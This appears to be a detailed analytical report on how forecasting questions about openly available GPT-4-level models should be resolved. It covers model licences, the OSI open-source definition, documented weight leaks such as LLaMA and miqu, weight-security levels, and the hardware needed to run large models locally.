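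Refusals matter much less for a downloadable model than for a closed one because, as Brammer warns, capable users may be able to remove the safety features and repurpose the model. A question about misuse should therefore ignore a model's refusals on release day, which are a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it a month later.

Legal bans have a different weakness because they only stop people willing to obey them. Meta forbids people to use Llama 3.1 for spam, but nothing in the file stops a spammer from doing so.

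### What the licences permit

The terms that developers attached to well-known open-weight models vary from almost none to a complete ban on business use:

| Licence | Example | Main limits on use | Main duties when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.1 405B | Companies above 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; many banned uses | Display "Built with Llama"; start derived models' names with "Llama" |
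| Mistral Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Non-commercial research only | Include the licence and a notice |
| Qwen License | Qwen2.5-72B | Commercial products above 100 million monthly users need Alibaba's permission | Credit Qwen in the documentation of derived models |
| DeepSeek License | DeepSeek-V3 | A list of banned uses | Impose the same bans on users and derived models |
| Apache 2.0 | Many smaller Qwen2.5 models | None | Keep notices; mark changed files |
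| MIT | DeepSeek-R1 | None | Keep the copyright notice |

The user threshold in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) applies only to June 2024, the calendar month before the model's release on 23 July. A start-up that had a million users then and has a billion now still doesn't need permission. The count includes users of everything the company and its affiliates offer, even products unrelated to Llama. Meta used the same threshold for Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) interpreted it as a way to lock out rivals, mentioning TikTok's owner ByteDance. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the threshold.

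Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024) sets a lower threshold than Meta's clause. It applies to any company whose product or service "has" more than 100 million monthly users, so, unlike under Meta's clause, a business can start below the limit and need permission after it grows. This is a more serious risk for a small company. The agreement doesn't list banned uses, though it reminds users to obey laws such as export controls.

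Meta's long list of banned uses covers obvious crimes, but also military uses, operating critical infrastructure, practicing a profession without a license, and presenting the model's output as human work. Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and that person must then delete the model. If Meta knows who the user is, it has a legal claim against them.

Meta also restricts how people use the model's output. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the Llama 3 licence banned using the model's answers to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence allows this, but if people distribute the resulting model, its name must begin with "Llama".

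Mistral AI's research licence is far stricter. Employees may not use the model in their daily work, and companies may not test it if the test is meant to lead to revenue. The same limits apply to the text it produces. The terms cover every copy, including one from a friend or a torrent. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024) nevertheless describes the model as having "open weights", which is correct whatever the licence.

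DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists its bans in an attachment to its model licence, and anyone who offers the model to others must pass them on. Developers who modify the model may choose a different licence for their version, but DeepSeek says they must keep at least the same bans. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that DeepSeek released the code for its V2 and V3 models under the MIT licence but the weights under its own licence. For R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, DeepSeek seemed to use only the MIT licence. A resolver who checks only the code's licence could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the weights.

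Summaries of a licence can be misleading. Brammer says Meta's threshold for Llama 2 was 700 million daily users and mentions a fee, but according to Fortune the clause counted monthly users and required companies above the threshold to seek a licence. *More, Better Open Source Options* reports that commercial use of Alibaba's 72B model requires "special arrangements", but the licence requires them only above 100 million users. Whoever resolves the question should read the licence that applied on the release date.

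### Whether Llama is open source

Meta calls Llama open source. When the company released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source drives innovation because it "enables many more developers to build with new technology", Fortune reported. The Llama 3.1 licence partly supports this argument. It lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and it also covers the code for running and further training it. The 700-million-user threshold affects only a handful of companies.

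The Open Source Initiative (OSI) rejected the "open source" label in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*. Its long-standing definition for software forbids discrimination against people or groups and against fields of activity. Meta's user threshold breaks the first rule, and its list of banned uses breaks the second. The OSI objected only to the use of the term for what it called "resources available to some users under some conditions", not to Meta's wish to hold back competitors.

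The OSI opposes bans on use because nobody can foresee which uses will be valuable. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices and rockets, for example. Meta's bans on work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure could block medical research or power grid maintenance. The OSI argued that even a duty to obey the law causes difficulties, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

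The OSI has the better case on what "open source" means, because programmers had used its definition for decades before Meta released Llama. Llama was still available, since almost anyone could download it and almost any business could use it. The Metaculus question's title doesn't mention open source, so the dispute shouldn't affect how the question resolves.

AI also raised a problem that the software definition had not covered. A programmer who wants to change an ordinary program needs its source code, but it was unclear what someone needs to change a trained model. On 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the OSI published its answer. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must provide:

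- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The requirement about training data is the most controversial. Developers must describe all the data, explain how they obtained and selected it, and list what outsiders can find publicly or buy. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, adds that developers must share any data they may legally redistribute. For data they cannot share, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough.

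Some critics wanted the OSI to require the release of all training data, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a system. The OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* also argues that privacy, copyright and other laws make it very hard to distribute large datasets internationally, and that a stricter rule would disadvantage open developers against closed ones. These are good practical reasons, but the exemption makes test scores harder to compare. Outsiders can't search a description of a dataset for benchmark questions, so even a model that meets the definition may have contaminated scores.

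Llama 3.1 falls short on data as well. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data Meta used for training or fine-tuning, and Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* concludes that Meta's secrecy about its sources conflicts with the definition. The OSI's later statement, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, argues that the Llama 3 licences fail regardless of the data, because they restrict what people can use the model for.

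The OSI's complaint that newer licences exclude people in the European Union doesn't apply to Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's agreement for Llama 3.1 has no such exclusion and makes Meta's Irish company the contracting party for European users. A commenter on the OSI's forum quoted the exclusion from the Llama 4 terms, where it applies only to multimodal models, which handle data other than text.

When volunteers tried out the new definition, five systems passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. None of them was close to GPT-4 in capability. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, which is "fully open" on Brammer's scale, would probably have passed if its licence had been changed. The Open Source Initiative says that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so anyone writing a question that depends on the definition needs to name someone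 else to apply it.

The Metaculus question resolved three months before the OSI published its AI definition, so forecasters could not have had that text in mind. But a market that had adopted the OSI's older standard in 2023 would have had to exclude Llama from the start.

### Two markets that used the term differently

The creator of Manifold's market on MMLU scores, whose concern was misuse, counted any model whose weights were accessible to people outside the organisation that developed it. He included models released only to researchers, such as the first Llama. He acknowledged that open-source programmers use the term "open source" differently.

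This was a sensible choice for his purpose, because a model that hundreds of research groups hold is hard to contain, whatever agreements they have signed. But the wording is too broad. Microsoft offered GPT-4 through its own products, so some of its staff may have had access to the weights, and a literal reader could claim that GPT-4 itself was open source. The creator obviously didn't mean that, and could have avoided the problem by requiring that members of the public, or a stated number of independent organisations, be able to obtain the weights.

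Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* had longer criteria that worked much less well. A model had to beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on "at least X standardized major benchmarks", and the creator promised to specify the number later but never did. A consensus of AI researchers also had to recognise the model's superiority, and the model had to be "verifiably open source, with its codebase freely available to the public".

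Most of the argument concerned the last of these conditions. One trader asked what a language model's codebase is, and noted that Meta had published its training code and that the code for running Llama had always been open. The trader argued that if "codebase" included the training data, the answer would always be No, because copyright prevents companies from publishing that data. A Manifold moderator, commenting as an ordinary user, thought there was a strong case for No because Llama 3.1 405B did not have a freely available codebase. Neither could show that the other had misread the criteria.

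The term "open source" caused a separate disagreement. One trader expected the result to depend on whether Llama counted, since Meta called it open source and others would insist on "open weights". Another had asked whether the creator meant the OSI's definition or simply "available". The criteria required only the codebase, and a trader suggested adding the weights. A developer could have met that requirement as written by publishing its code and keeping the trained model private.

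The creator seems to have stopped answering questions. The market closed as N/A on 9 May, at least four months after its deadline. The reason is unconfirmed, but the lack of a set number of benchmarks that a model had to win would have been enough, even if every trader had agreed that Llama was open source.

A better access condition would have avoided both disputed terms. It could have required that any member of the public be able to download the complete weights by the deadline without individual approval, whatever the licence, and that publicly available software be able to run them. The software requirement, which anyone's software could meet, addresses some traders' worry about weights being made available without code.

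### Choosing the access test

The test should depend on the writer's purpose, because the same release can count as available for one purpose and not for another. Someone worried about misuse only needs to know whether the public can obtain the weights, with or without the developer's permission.

For commercial use, the rules should describe a typical customer, such as a company with ten million users that wants to put the model in a paid product without negotiating with the developer. This company could use Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen2.5-72B, but not Mistral Large 2. Requiring the licence to permit "any commercial use" would exclude Llama because of a clause that affects almost nobody.

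The right test for scientific study depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A university researcher who wants to examine or modify a finished model needs the weights and a licence that permits research, such as Mistral's. Someone who wants to know how the training data shaped the model also needs the data information and training code. The OSI's definition is a reasonable minimum for this work, but a project that has to search the data itself should require the full dataset.

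The Metaculus title states no purpose, but its wording is closest to the test for misuse, since it sets no condition on the licence.

| Purpose of the question | Access test | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Any member of the public can obtain the weights; ignore the licence and the model's refusals | Pass | Pass |
| Commercial use | An ordinary company can lawfully use the weights in a paid product without special permission | Pass | Fail |
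| Scientific study of the finished model | A university researcher can lawfully obtain, run and modify the weights | Pass | Pass |
| Scientific study of the training | The release meets the Open Source AI Definition | Fail | Fail |

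## Leaked weights: how they happen and whether they count

The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked almost seven months before the Metaculus question opened, so forecasters had reason to wonder whether a leaked model would count. They never found out, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B itself, but the answer could decide a future question.

### Four leaks

| Model | When the weights became public | How they got out | Developer's response |
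|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | A breach of the developer's systems | Takedown notices |
| LLaMA (four sizes) | 3 March 2023 | Probably someone with approved access | Takedown notices |
| miqu-1-70b | About 28 January 2024 | An employee of an early-access customer | A request for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Reportedly about a day before 23 July 2024 | Reportedly a Hugging Face repository | Official release, as planned |

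NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating pictures. Its developer, Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022 and suffered a breach three days later. On 30 November, almost eight weeks after the breach, Anlatan (2022) complained to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that a user was distributing its model and development code for the second time. Anlatan listed 23 of other users' copies of the repository, all with "4chan-lowvram-ver" in their names. The name suggests that the files had circulated on the anonymous forum 4chan and that someone had adapted them for graphics cards with little memory. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2022) includes another notice about NovelAI, dated 22 November.

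LLaMA leaked differently. Meta began taking applications from researchers on 24 February 2023, and a 4chan user posted a torrent of the model on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also share pieces of the file with one another, so the developer has no central server to shut down. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the torrent contained the full set of models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights.

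Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also tried to have copies taken down. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2023) has an entry on LLaMA dated 6 March, and Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice dated 20 March about a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network because more than 100 users had copied llama-dl and Meta's agents alleged that most of the copies also infringed.

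US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley doubted that "leak" was the right word. In their letter to Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023), they argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered having them use the model on its own servers instead. Meta's answers are unconfirmed. The senators' argument was reasonable, since Meta had given outsiders the complete file and had little besides the recipients' promises to stop it from spreading.

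VentureBeat reported that the miqu leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face and someone posted the link on 4chan. Users soon suspected that it came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the file as a quantized, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained on top of Meta's Llama 2. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, and a watermark is a hidden mark that can identify a copy. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not demand the file's removal.

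The evidence for an early leak of Llama 3.1 405B is thinner. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter issue from the day of the release, reports that a file of almost 820 gigabytes leaked through a Hugging Face repository and reached 4chan. It puts "accidentally" in quotation marks and doesn't identify who was responsible. Dataconomy (2024) reported that benchmark results for the model also leaked, but those don't let anyone run it. Stable Diffusion, the image generator on which NovelAI based its own, may also have leaked early, in August 2022. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes reports that Stable Diffusion appeared on 4chan before its official release.

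A leak this close to a release hardly matters to a forecaster unless the deadline falls between the two, which it did not for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Most leaks came from people who already had the file

Only the NovelAI case was clearly a break-in. Mistral attributed miqu to a customer's employee. Nobody has publicly identified the person who first shared LLaMA, but Meta had been sending the weights to approved applicants for a week, so one of them is a much more likely source than a hacker. If the newsletter is right, the Llama 3.1 file came from a place where someone had put it to prepare for the release.

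The number of holders matters a great deal. Suppose that each has the same small chance p of leaking the file within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 0.5% with five holders and about 39% with 500. This value of p is invented, and real holders differ in how careful they are. But a file that hundreds of people have will probably not stay private for many years, even if each of them is trustworthy by ordinary standards.

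A closed model can have millions of users without adding to this risk in the same way, because they receive only its answers. Only some staff at OpenAI, and perhaps at Microsoft, could copy GPT-4's weights. A company can also monitor its own servers, restrict who logs in to them and investigate suspicious transfers, but it can't do any of this on a university's computers after sending the weights there.

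Early-access customers fall in between. Mistral could mark each customer's copy differently, and a watermark may have helped it trace miqu, though Mensch did not say how the company identified the source. Watermarks can deter a leak if customers know about them, but they don't help recover the file afterwards.

### RAND's security levels

Keeping the number of holders small doesn't stop a capable thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divides possible attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level for each. A developer at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by attackers of the corresponding class.

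| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states' hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, which is the opposite of what Meta did with LLaMA. They thought that defending against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years, so a developer that follows all the easier advice could still lose its weights to a determined government.

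But such a theft probably wouldn't resolve a forecasting question. An intelligence agency that stole GPT-4 would have good reason to keep both the file and the theft secret. LLaMA became "widely available for download" after a leaker who wanted everyone to have it released it. Someone worried about national security and someone betting on a public leak should therefore estimate different probabilities, even for the same model.

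Anthropic reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. At 10 megabits per second, which is plenty for sending text answers, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take seven and a half days, giving the company that long to notice.

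Some widely reported incidents since then involved source code, not weights. In March 2026 a packaging error led Anthropic to publish about 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that Anthropic said the leak exposed no weights. The OECD page also covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, but this would have involved collecting the model's answers to train their own models, not taking its weights.

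Hackers stole source code from Mistral as well. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that they took internal repositories and threatened to publish them, while the company maintained that its core systems were unaffected. The report doesn't mention weights, but it's an automatically generated summary of news reports, so it's weak evidence on the details. A resolver should be careful with headlines about stolen "AI models", because "model" often covers any software an AI company owns.

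### GPT-4's own weights

As far as is publicly known, GPT-4's weights have never leaked, and OpenAI has never released them. In August 2025, OpenAI published two downloadable language models called gpt-oss, but these are separate, newer models.

Manifold traders did not expect a release. Their market, *When will GPT-4 be open-sourced?*, followed a lawsuit in which Elon Musk asked for OpenAI to return to open source. On an old copy of the page, they gave 2024 a 1.6% chance, 2025 3%, 2026 9% and "later/never" 86%. According to a comment under the market, people had to be able to download GPT-4 and run it themselves, even if that took a few expensive processors. By that standard, a paper about the model would not count.

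This distinction came up in July 2023, when the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it claimed were details of GPT-4's design, including a total of about 1.8 trillion weights. Many people called this a leak. OpenAI did not confirm the details. Even if they were correct, they covered only the number and arrangement of the weights, not the values needed to run GPT-4.

If GPT-4's weights leaked, they would meet the capability condition of the Metaculus question, which requires a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4. The resolver would have to check that the file was the March 2023 version or something at least as good, because a heavily quantized copy might be less capable.

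### Deciding whether a leak counts

A torrent that anyone can open fits the ordinary meaning of "widely available for download". The title of Metaculus's earlier question about OPT-175B mentioned leaks, which also supports counting them, though Metaculus may have mentioned them because it would not have counted them otherwise. The detailed rules of the GPT-4 question might settle this, but a resolver who had only the title should count a leak. Leaks should be excluded only if the question is about commercial use.

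If the rules allow leaks, the resolver has to examine the leaked file itself. For a question about capability, it often doesn't matter whether the file is genuine. If it matches the original GPT-4 on the agreed tests, a GPT-4-level model is available, whoever made it. The file's origin matters if the question names a particular model, or if the resolver wants to rely on the developer's published scores instead of rerunning the tests.

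Confirmation from the developer is the best evidence of a leaked model's origin. If the developer later releases the model officially, anyone can also compare the hashes of the leaked and official files, which are short codes calculated from their contents. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash, so a match confirms that the leak is genuine. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is fake, because converting a genuine file to another format also changes its hash.

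Without either of these, the resolver can run the file and the developer's hosted model on several hundred identical prompts, with as little randomness as possible. Nearly identical answers to obscure requests suggest that the two are the same model or close relatives, but merely similar answers don't, because developers often train one model on another's output. The prompt format, which first led users to suspect Mistral in the miqu case, is even weaker evidence because anyone can copy it.

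File size is useful mainly for spotting fakes. Llama 3.1 405B should take up about 810 gigabytes, so the "almost 820GB" in the newsletter was about right. A 100-gigabyte file would have needed an explanation, such as extreme quantization. But a file of the correct size could still contain random numbers. Any leaked file could also contain malicious software, so it is safer to test one on a computer with nothing valuable on it.

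Takedowns can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so they deserve less attention than they usually get. The Decoder reported that Anthropic targeted more than 8,000 copies when it tried to contain the Claude Code leak, and the code kept spreading. The comparison is imperfect because source code is far smaller than a large model's weights and easier to repost, but LLaMA's weights were also large and remained available by torrent.

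A takedown matters if it comes early enough. If a file is online for an hour and nobody outside the company can produce a copy afterwards, the model was never widely available. The resolver should therefore check again after the first takedown notices are sent.

No fixed number of copies makes a model "widely available", and counts can mislead. GitHub's 403 repositories were not 403 copies of LLaMA. Meta's agents accused the original repository of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of the model, so a repository could be on the list just for helping people find it. The number of links is also a poor measure of availability, because hundreds may lead to one file that no longer exists, while a single torrent with many participants can serve anyone who wants the model.

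A better rule would test access directly, much as for a gated download. Three unconnected people would try to get the complete file from a public source, without paying or receiving a private invitation, once when the leak becomes known and again two weeks later. If at least two succeed both times, the model counts as widely available. A file that circulates only among a few buyers or in a closed chat group would rightly fail this test. Downloading the file may be illegal, depending on the country, so the rules should also accept reports from several independent researchers or journalists who have already run the model.

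Developers have little incentive to confirm a leak quickly, and some may never comment. Meta came close to this with LLaMA when it declined to deny the leak. Judges should treat silence as no evidence either way and rely on the tests. If a question depends on the file's origin, the rules should set a cutoff for evidence, perhaps 30 days after the deadline. If the evidence is still inconclusive then, the question should resolve No, provided the rules included this from the start. The leak must have happened before the deadline, but confirmation can come later. Mensch's statement about miqu came a few days after the upload, and the delay did not make it less informative.

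### Was miqu near GPT-4?

Miqu passes most of this procedure easily. Mensch confirmed where it came from, and the file was still on Hugging Face when VentureBeat reported on it. People could clearly use it. In *Might consider attribution*, the Hugging Face discussion under Mensch's comment, one user described running it on a $30-a-month rented server and getting answers to short requests in under a minute. Another objected that everyone was celebrating a stolen model. That is a fair complaint about people's conduct, but it doesn't affect whether the public could download the file.

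The excitement came from claims about miqu's quality. VentureBeat reported that miqu was approaching GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue, and suggested that an open model of GPT-4's class would be a "watershed moment". Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, thought further-trained versions might outperform GPT-4 "pretty soon". The Decoder gave a more restrained account, reporting that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, in most of the first community tests, and beat every language model except GPT-4 in one.

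Miqu's results on broader knowledge were much less impressive. XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, a digest of online discussions, gives miqu 84.5 on EQ-Bench but only 74 on MMLU, against 86.4 for the original GPT-4. Miqu therefore got about 26% of the MMLU questions wrong, nearly twice GPT-4's rate of about 14%. The 12-point gap is far too large to be chance on an exam this long, and far larger than any reasonable margin for calling two models equal.

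The digest doesn't give the prompts used to get miqu's score, and different prompts can change a result by several points, though it's implausible that a different prompt would raise the score to GPT-4's level. The digest also says that Mistral's chief executive confirmed the results, but the statement VentureBeat quotes confirms only where the model came from.

TechBriefly (2024) reports another test, in which GPT-4, Mixtral and two other models got perfect marks in two rounds, and miqu did not beat any of them. If Mixtral and GPT-4 tie at the maximum, the test is too easy to separate strong models, so even a perfect score from miqu would not have shown that it matched GPT-4.

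Quantization probably reduced miqu's quality somewhat. Users soon posted "unquantized" versions, but these only stored the compressed weights in a larger format, without restoring the lost precision. One of them pointed out in the Hugging Face discussion that Mistral's original 16-bit file would have been better, and users repeatedly asked Mensch to publish it. But a resolver has to judge the file the public can get, and even the original would probably have scored well below GPT-4 on MMLU.

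Under a rule that counts leaks, miqu would therefore have met the access condition in January 2024 but failed the capability condition. VentureBeat also took Mensch's closing "stay tuned" as a hint that Mistral had a model at GPT-4's level or above. He may have meant that, but a hint about an unreleased model doesn't show that people could download one that capable.

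## Checking whether a model can be run locally

Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, but hardly anyone could have started it on a home computer. Whether a model counts as running locally depends on which machine the writer of the question has in mind. Three standards cover most cases:

- a server, owned or rented, with several data-centre graphics cards (a common type has eight cards of 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total);
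- a workstation, meaning a desktop computer with two or more consumer graphics cards, typically of 24 GB each;
- a single consumer card, such as Nvidia's 24 GB RTX 4090, or a laptop.

A rented server is "local" only in a loose sense, because someone else owns the computer. That is enough when the question is about misuse or independence from a supplier, but not when a hospital's records must stay in the building.

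### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if all the weights fit in fast memory. The requirement is

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

At the usual 16 bits, a weight takes two bytes, so SemiAnalysis puts the minimum for a model with 7 billion weights at 14 GB. Quantization reduces this in proportion. The weights alone take up:

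| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| A 72B model, such as Qwen2.5-72B | 144 GB | 72 GB | 36 GB |
| A 27B model | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B is too big for the 640 GB server, but it fits at 8 bits. Even at 4 bits, it is too big for an ordinary workstation. A 72B model at 4 bits is too big for one 24 GB card but fits on two. In March 2024, Willison (2024) described a method for further training a 70B model on two such cards, which takes more memory than running it.

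Real 4-bit files are a little larger than the table suggests, because they also contain scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per weight. One popular 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is a 42 GB download, or 0.6 bytes per weight.

Working memory is harder to predict. Most of it is the key-value cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written to avoid recalculating them, so the cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI estimated that 27B is the largest model size that fits on an RTX 4090 with a text of about 8,000 tokens. In ordinary gigabytes, the estimate is 23.8 GB in total, with 14.6 GB for the weights, 7.1 GB for the cache and 2.1 GB for other software needs. The same method gives a limit of about 40B for the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.

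These limits fall quickly as the text gets longer. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then need about 16 GB. That leaves room on an RTX 4090 for a model of only about 11B parameters. Software can shrink the cache, and some models need a much smaller one than Epoch AI assumed, so these figures are only a guide.

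GPT-4 itself would have failed all of these tests. If the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion weights is right, it would take up 900 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Local use became realistic because developers learned to get similar quality from far fewer weights. Erdil (2024) reported in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that by December 2024 even the leading models were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

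### Models that use only some of their weights

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

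The design reduces calculation but not memory use, because the router may pick different experts for the next token and the computer has to keep all of them loaded. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs 671 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than the eight-card server has, and about 336 GB at 4 bits. A resolver who estimated memory from the "37B active" in a description would get a figure about 18 times too low and could wrongly conclude that the model would run on a gaming card.

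### How fast it runs

To write one token, the computer has to read every weight that the token uses. It can usually do the arithmetic faster than it can fetch the weights, so, as the hosting company OpenMetal's *LLM Inference* explains, memory bandwidth sets the pace. This gives an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A good consumer graphics card reads its memory at about 1,000 GB a second. For a 72B model at 4 bits, it must read 36 GB per token, so it can generate at most 1,000 ÷ 36, or about 28 tokens a second. The model needs two 24 GB cards, but if each holds half the layers and they run one after the other, the limit for a single answer stays the same.

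Mixture-of-experts models are much easier to run at a good speed than to fit in memory. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3 requires reading about 18.5 GB per token, so a machine with enough memory that reads 320 GB a second could reach 17 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B requires reading 203 GB per token, so the same machine could not reach two tokens a second.

"It runs" is a poor standard because software can leave some of the weights on a disk and fetch them when needed, which lets almost any computer run almost any model, however slowly. By the same rule, with a disk that reads 5 GB a second, Llama 3.1 405B at 4 bits would take about 40 seconds per token, and a 500-word answer would take nearly eight hours. That is too slow to be usable, but it would count as running locally if the question set no minimum speed.

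### What quantization costs

Quantization rounds each weight to one of 2^b values, where b is the number of bits used per weight. If the values are evenly spaced, the largest rounding error is 1 / (2 × (2^b − 1)) of the range they cover.

| Bits | Possible values | Largest error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 16.7% |

Each bit removed from the weights roughly doubles the rounding error. Good methods reduce the damage by giving each small group of weights its own range and storing the most sensitive weights more precisely. As a rule of thumb, a model loses almost no quality at 8 bits, a little at 4 bits, and much more somewhere below that. The loss varies with the model and the method, so a resolver can't subtract a standard number of points from the published score.

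The right measurement changes only the number of bits and keeps the model, questions and prompts the same. It also needs a test with many questions, such as MMLU, because a two-point loss would be smaller than HumanEval's sampling error.

Many quantized copies of models have never been tested. Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* sensibly allows quantized copies and counts the memory that a model takes up on an ordinary graphics card, but a trader who looked for scores complained that most models have "5-20 quantized variants that nobody ever tested". Another trader cited a study in which a 4B model from Alibaba still scored over 70% on MMLU at 8 bits. That was enough for the market's GPT-3.5 threshold, but measuring how much quantization lowered the score would also require the same model's score at 16 bits.

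A model's 4-bit copy may fall clearly short of the original GPT-4 even if the full version matches it. The full version should be tested if the question is only about downloads, because the public can get it, even if few people can run it. For a question about local use, the copy that fits on the named machine must itself match GPT-4. Otherwise, the answer could rely on the full version's quality and the 4-bit copy's memory needs, although nobody would be running a GPT-4-level model at home. A copy that misses GPT-4's score by less than the agreed margin should still count, as any other model would.

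### What ran on a laptop in December 2024

In the best-known account, *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop*, Willison (2024) ran Llama 3.3 70B on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, bought in January 2023. Meta said the model performed similarly to its 405B model. Such laptops can hold much larger models than an RTX 4090 can because their graphics processor shares the main memory.

On Willison's first attempt, the model used up all the memory and crashed the machine. It ran after he closed his web browser and code editor. The model wrote a letter to a mayor about shelters for pelicans and, in a single attempt, produced a working web page that showed the preview images for a YouTube video. Willison thought the page was worse than one he had made with Anthropic's Claude, though he had refined that one over several attempts.

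He also measured a second 4-bit version, a 37 GB download. Memory use peaked at 40 GB, and the model wrote 723 tokens in about 83 seconds, or 8.7 a second. At that speed the laptop was reading roughly 320 GB of weights a second, about a third of what a fast graphics card can read. Most people read more slowly than 8.7 tokens a second, so this was fast enough for short answers. A 20,000-token chain of reasoning would have taken 38 minutes.

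It is less certain that the model was "GPT-4 class". Willison based this description on his own use and on the model's ranking on LiveBench, a set of tests designed to avoid contamination, where it was almost level with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. This helps his case, because Turbo is a more demanding comparison than the original GPT-4. But he pointed out that an unusually high score for following instructions probably raised the model's average, and that LiveBench had tested the full model, so his quantized copies would likely score lower.

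His claim is probably right for the original GPT-4, because the model could lose some quality and still match it. A strict resolver would still want scores for the 42 GB file itself. So by the end of 2024, a GPT-4-level model ran on a suitable server and probably on an expensive laptop, but a typical laptop, with 16 GB of memory or less, could not load it.

### One RTX 4090 by March 2025

Manifold also had a market titled "an LLM as capable as GPT-4 runs on one 4090 by March 2025", which traders gave a 31% chance around January 2025. Its detailed rules and final result are unconfirmed. Willison's laptop run would not have resolved this market, because even the smaller of his two files is far too big for the 4090's 24 GB of memory.

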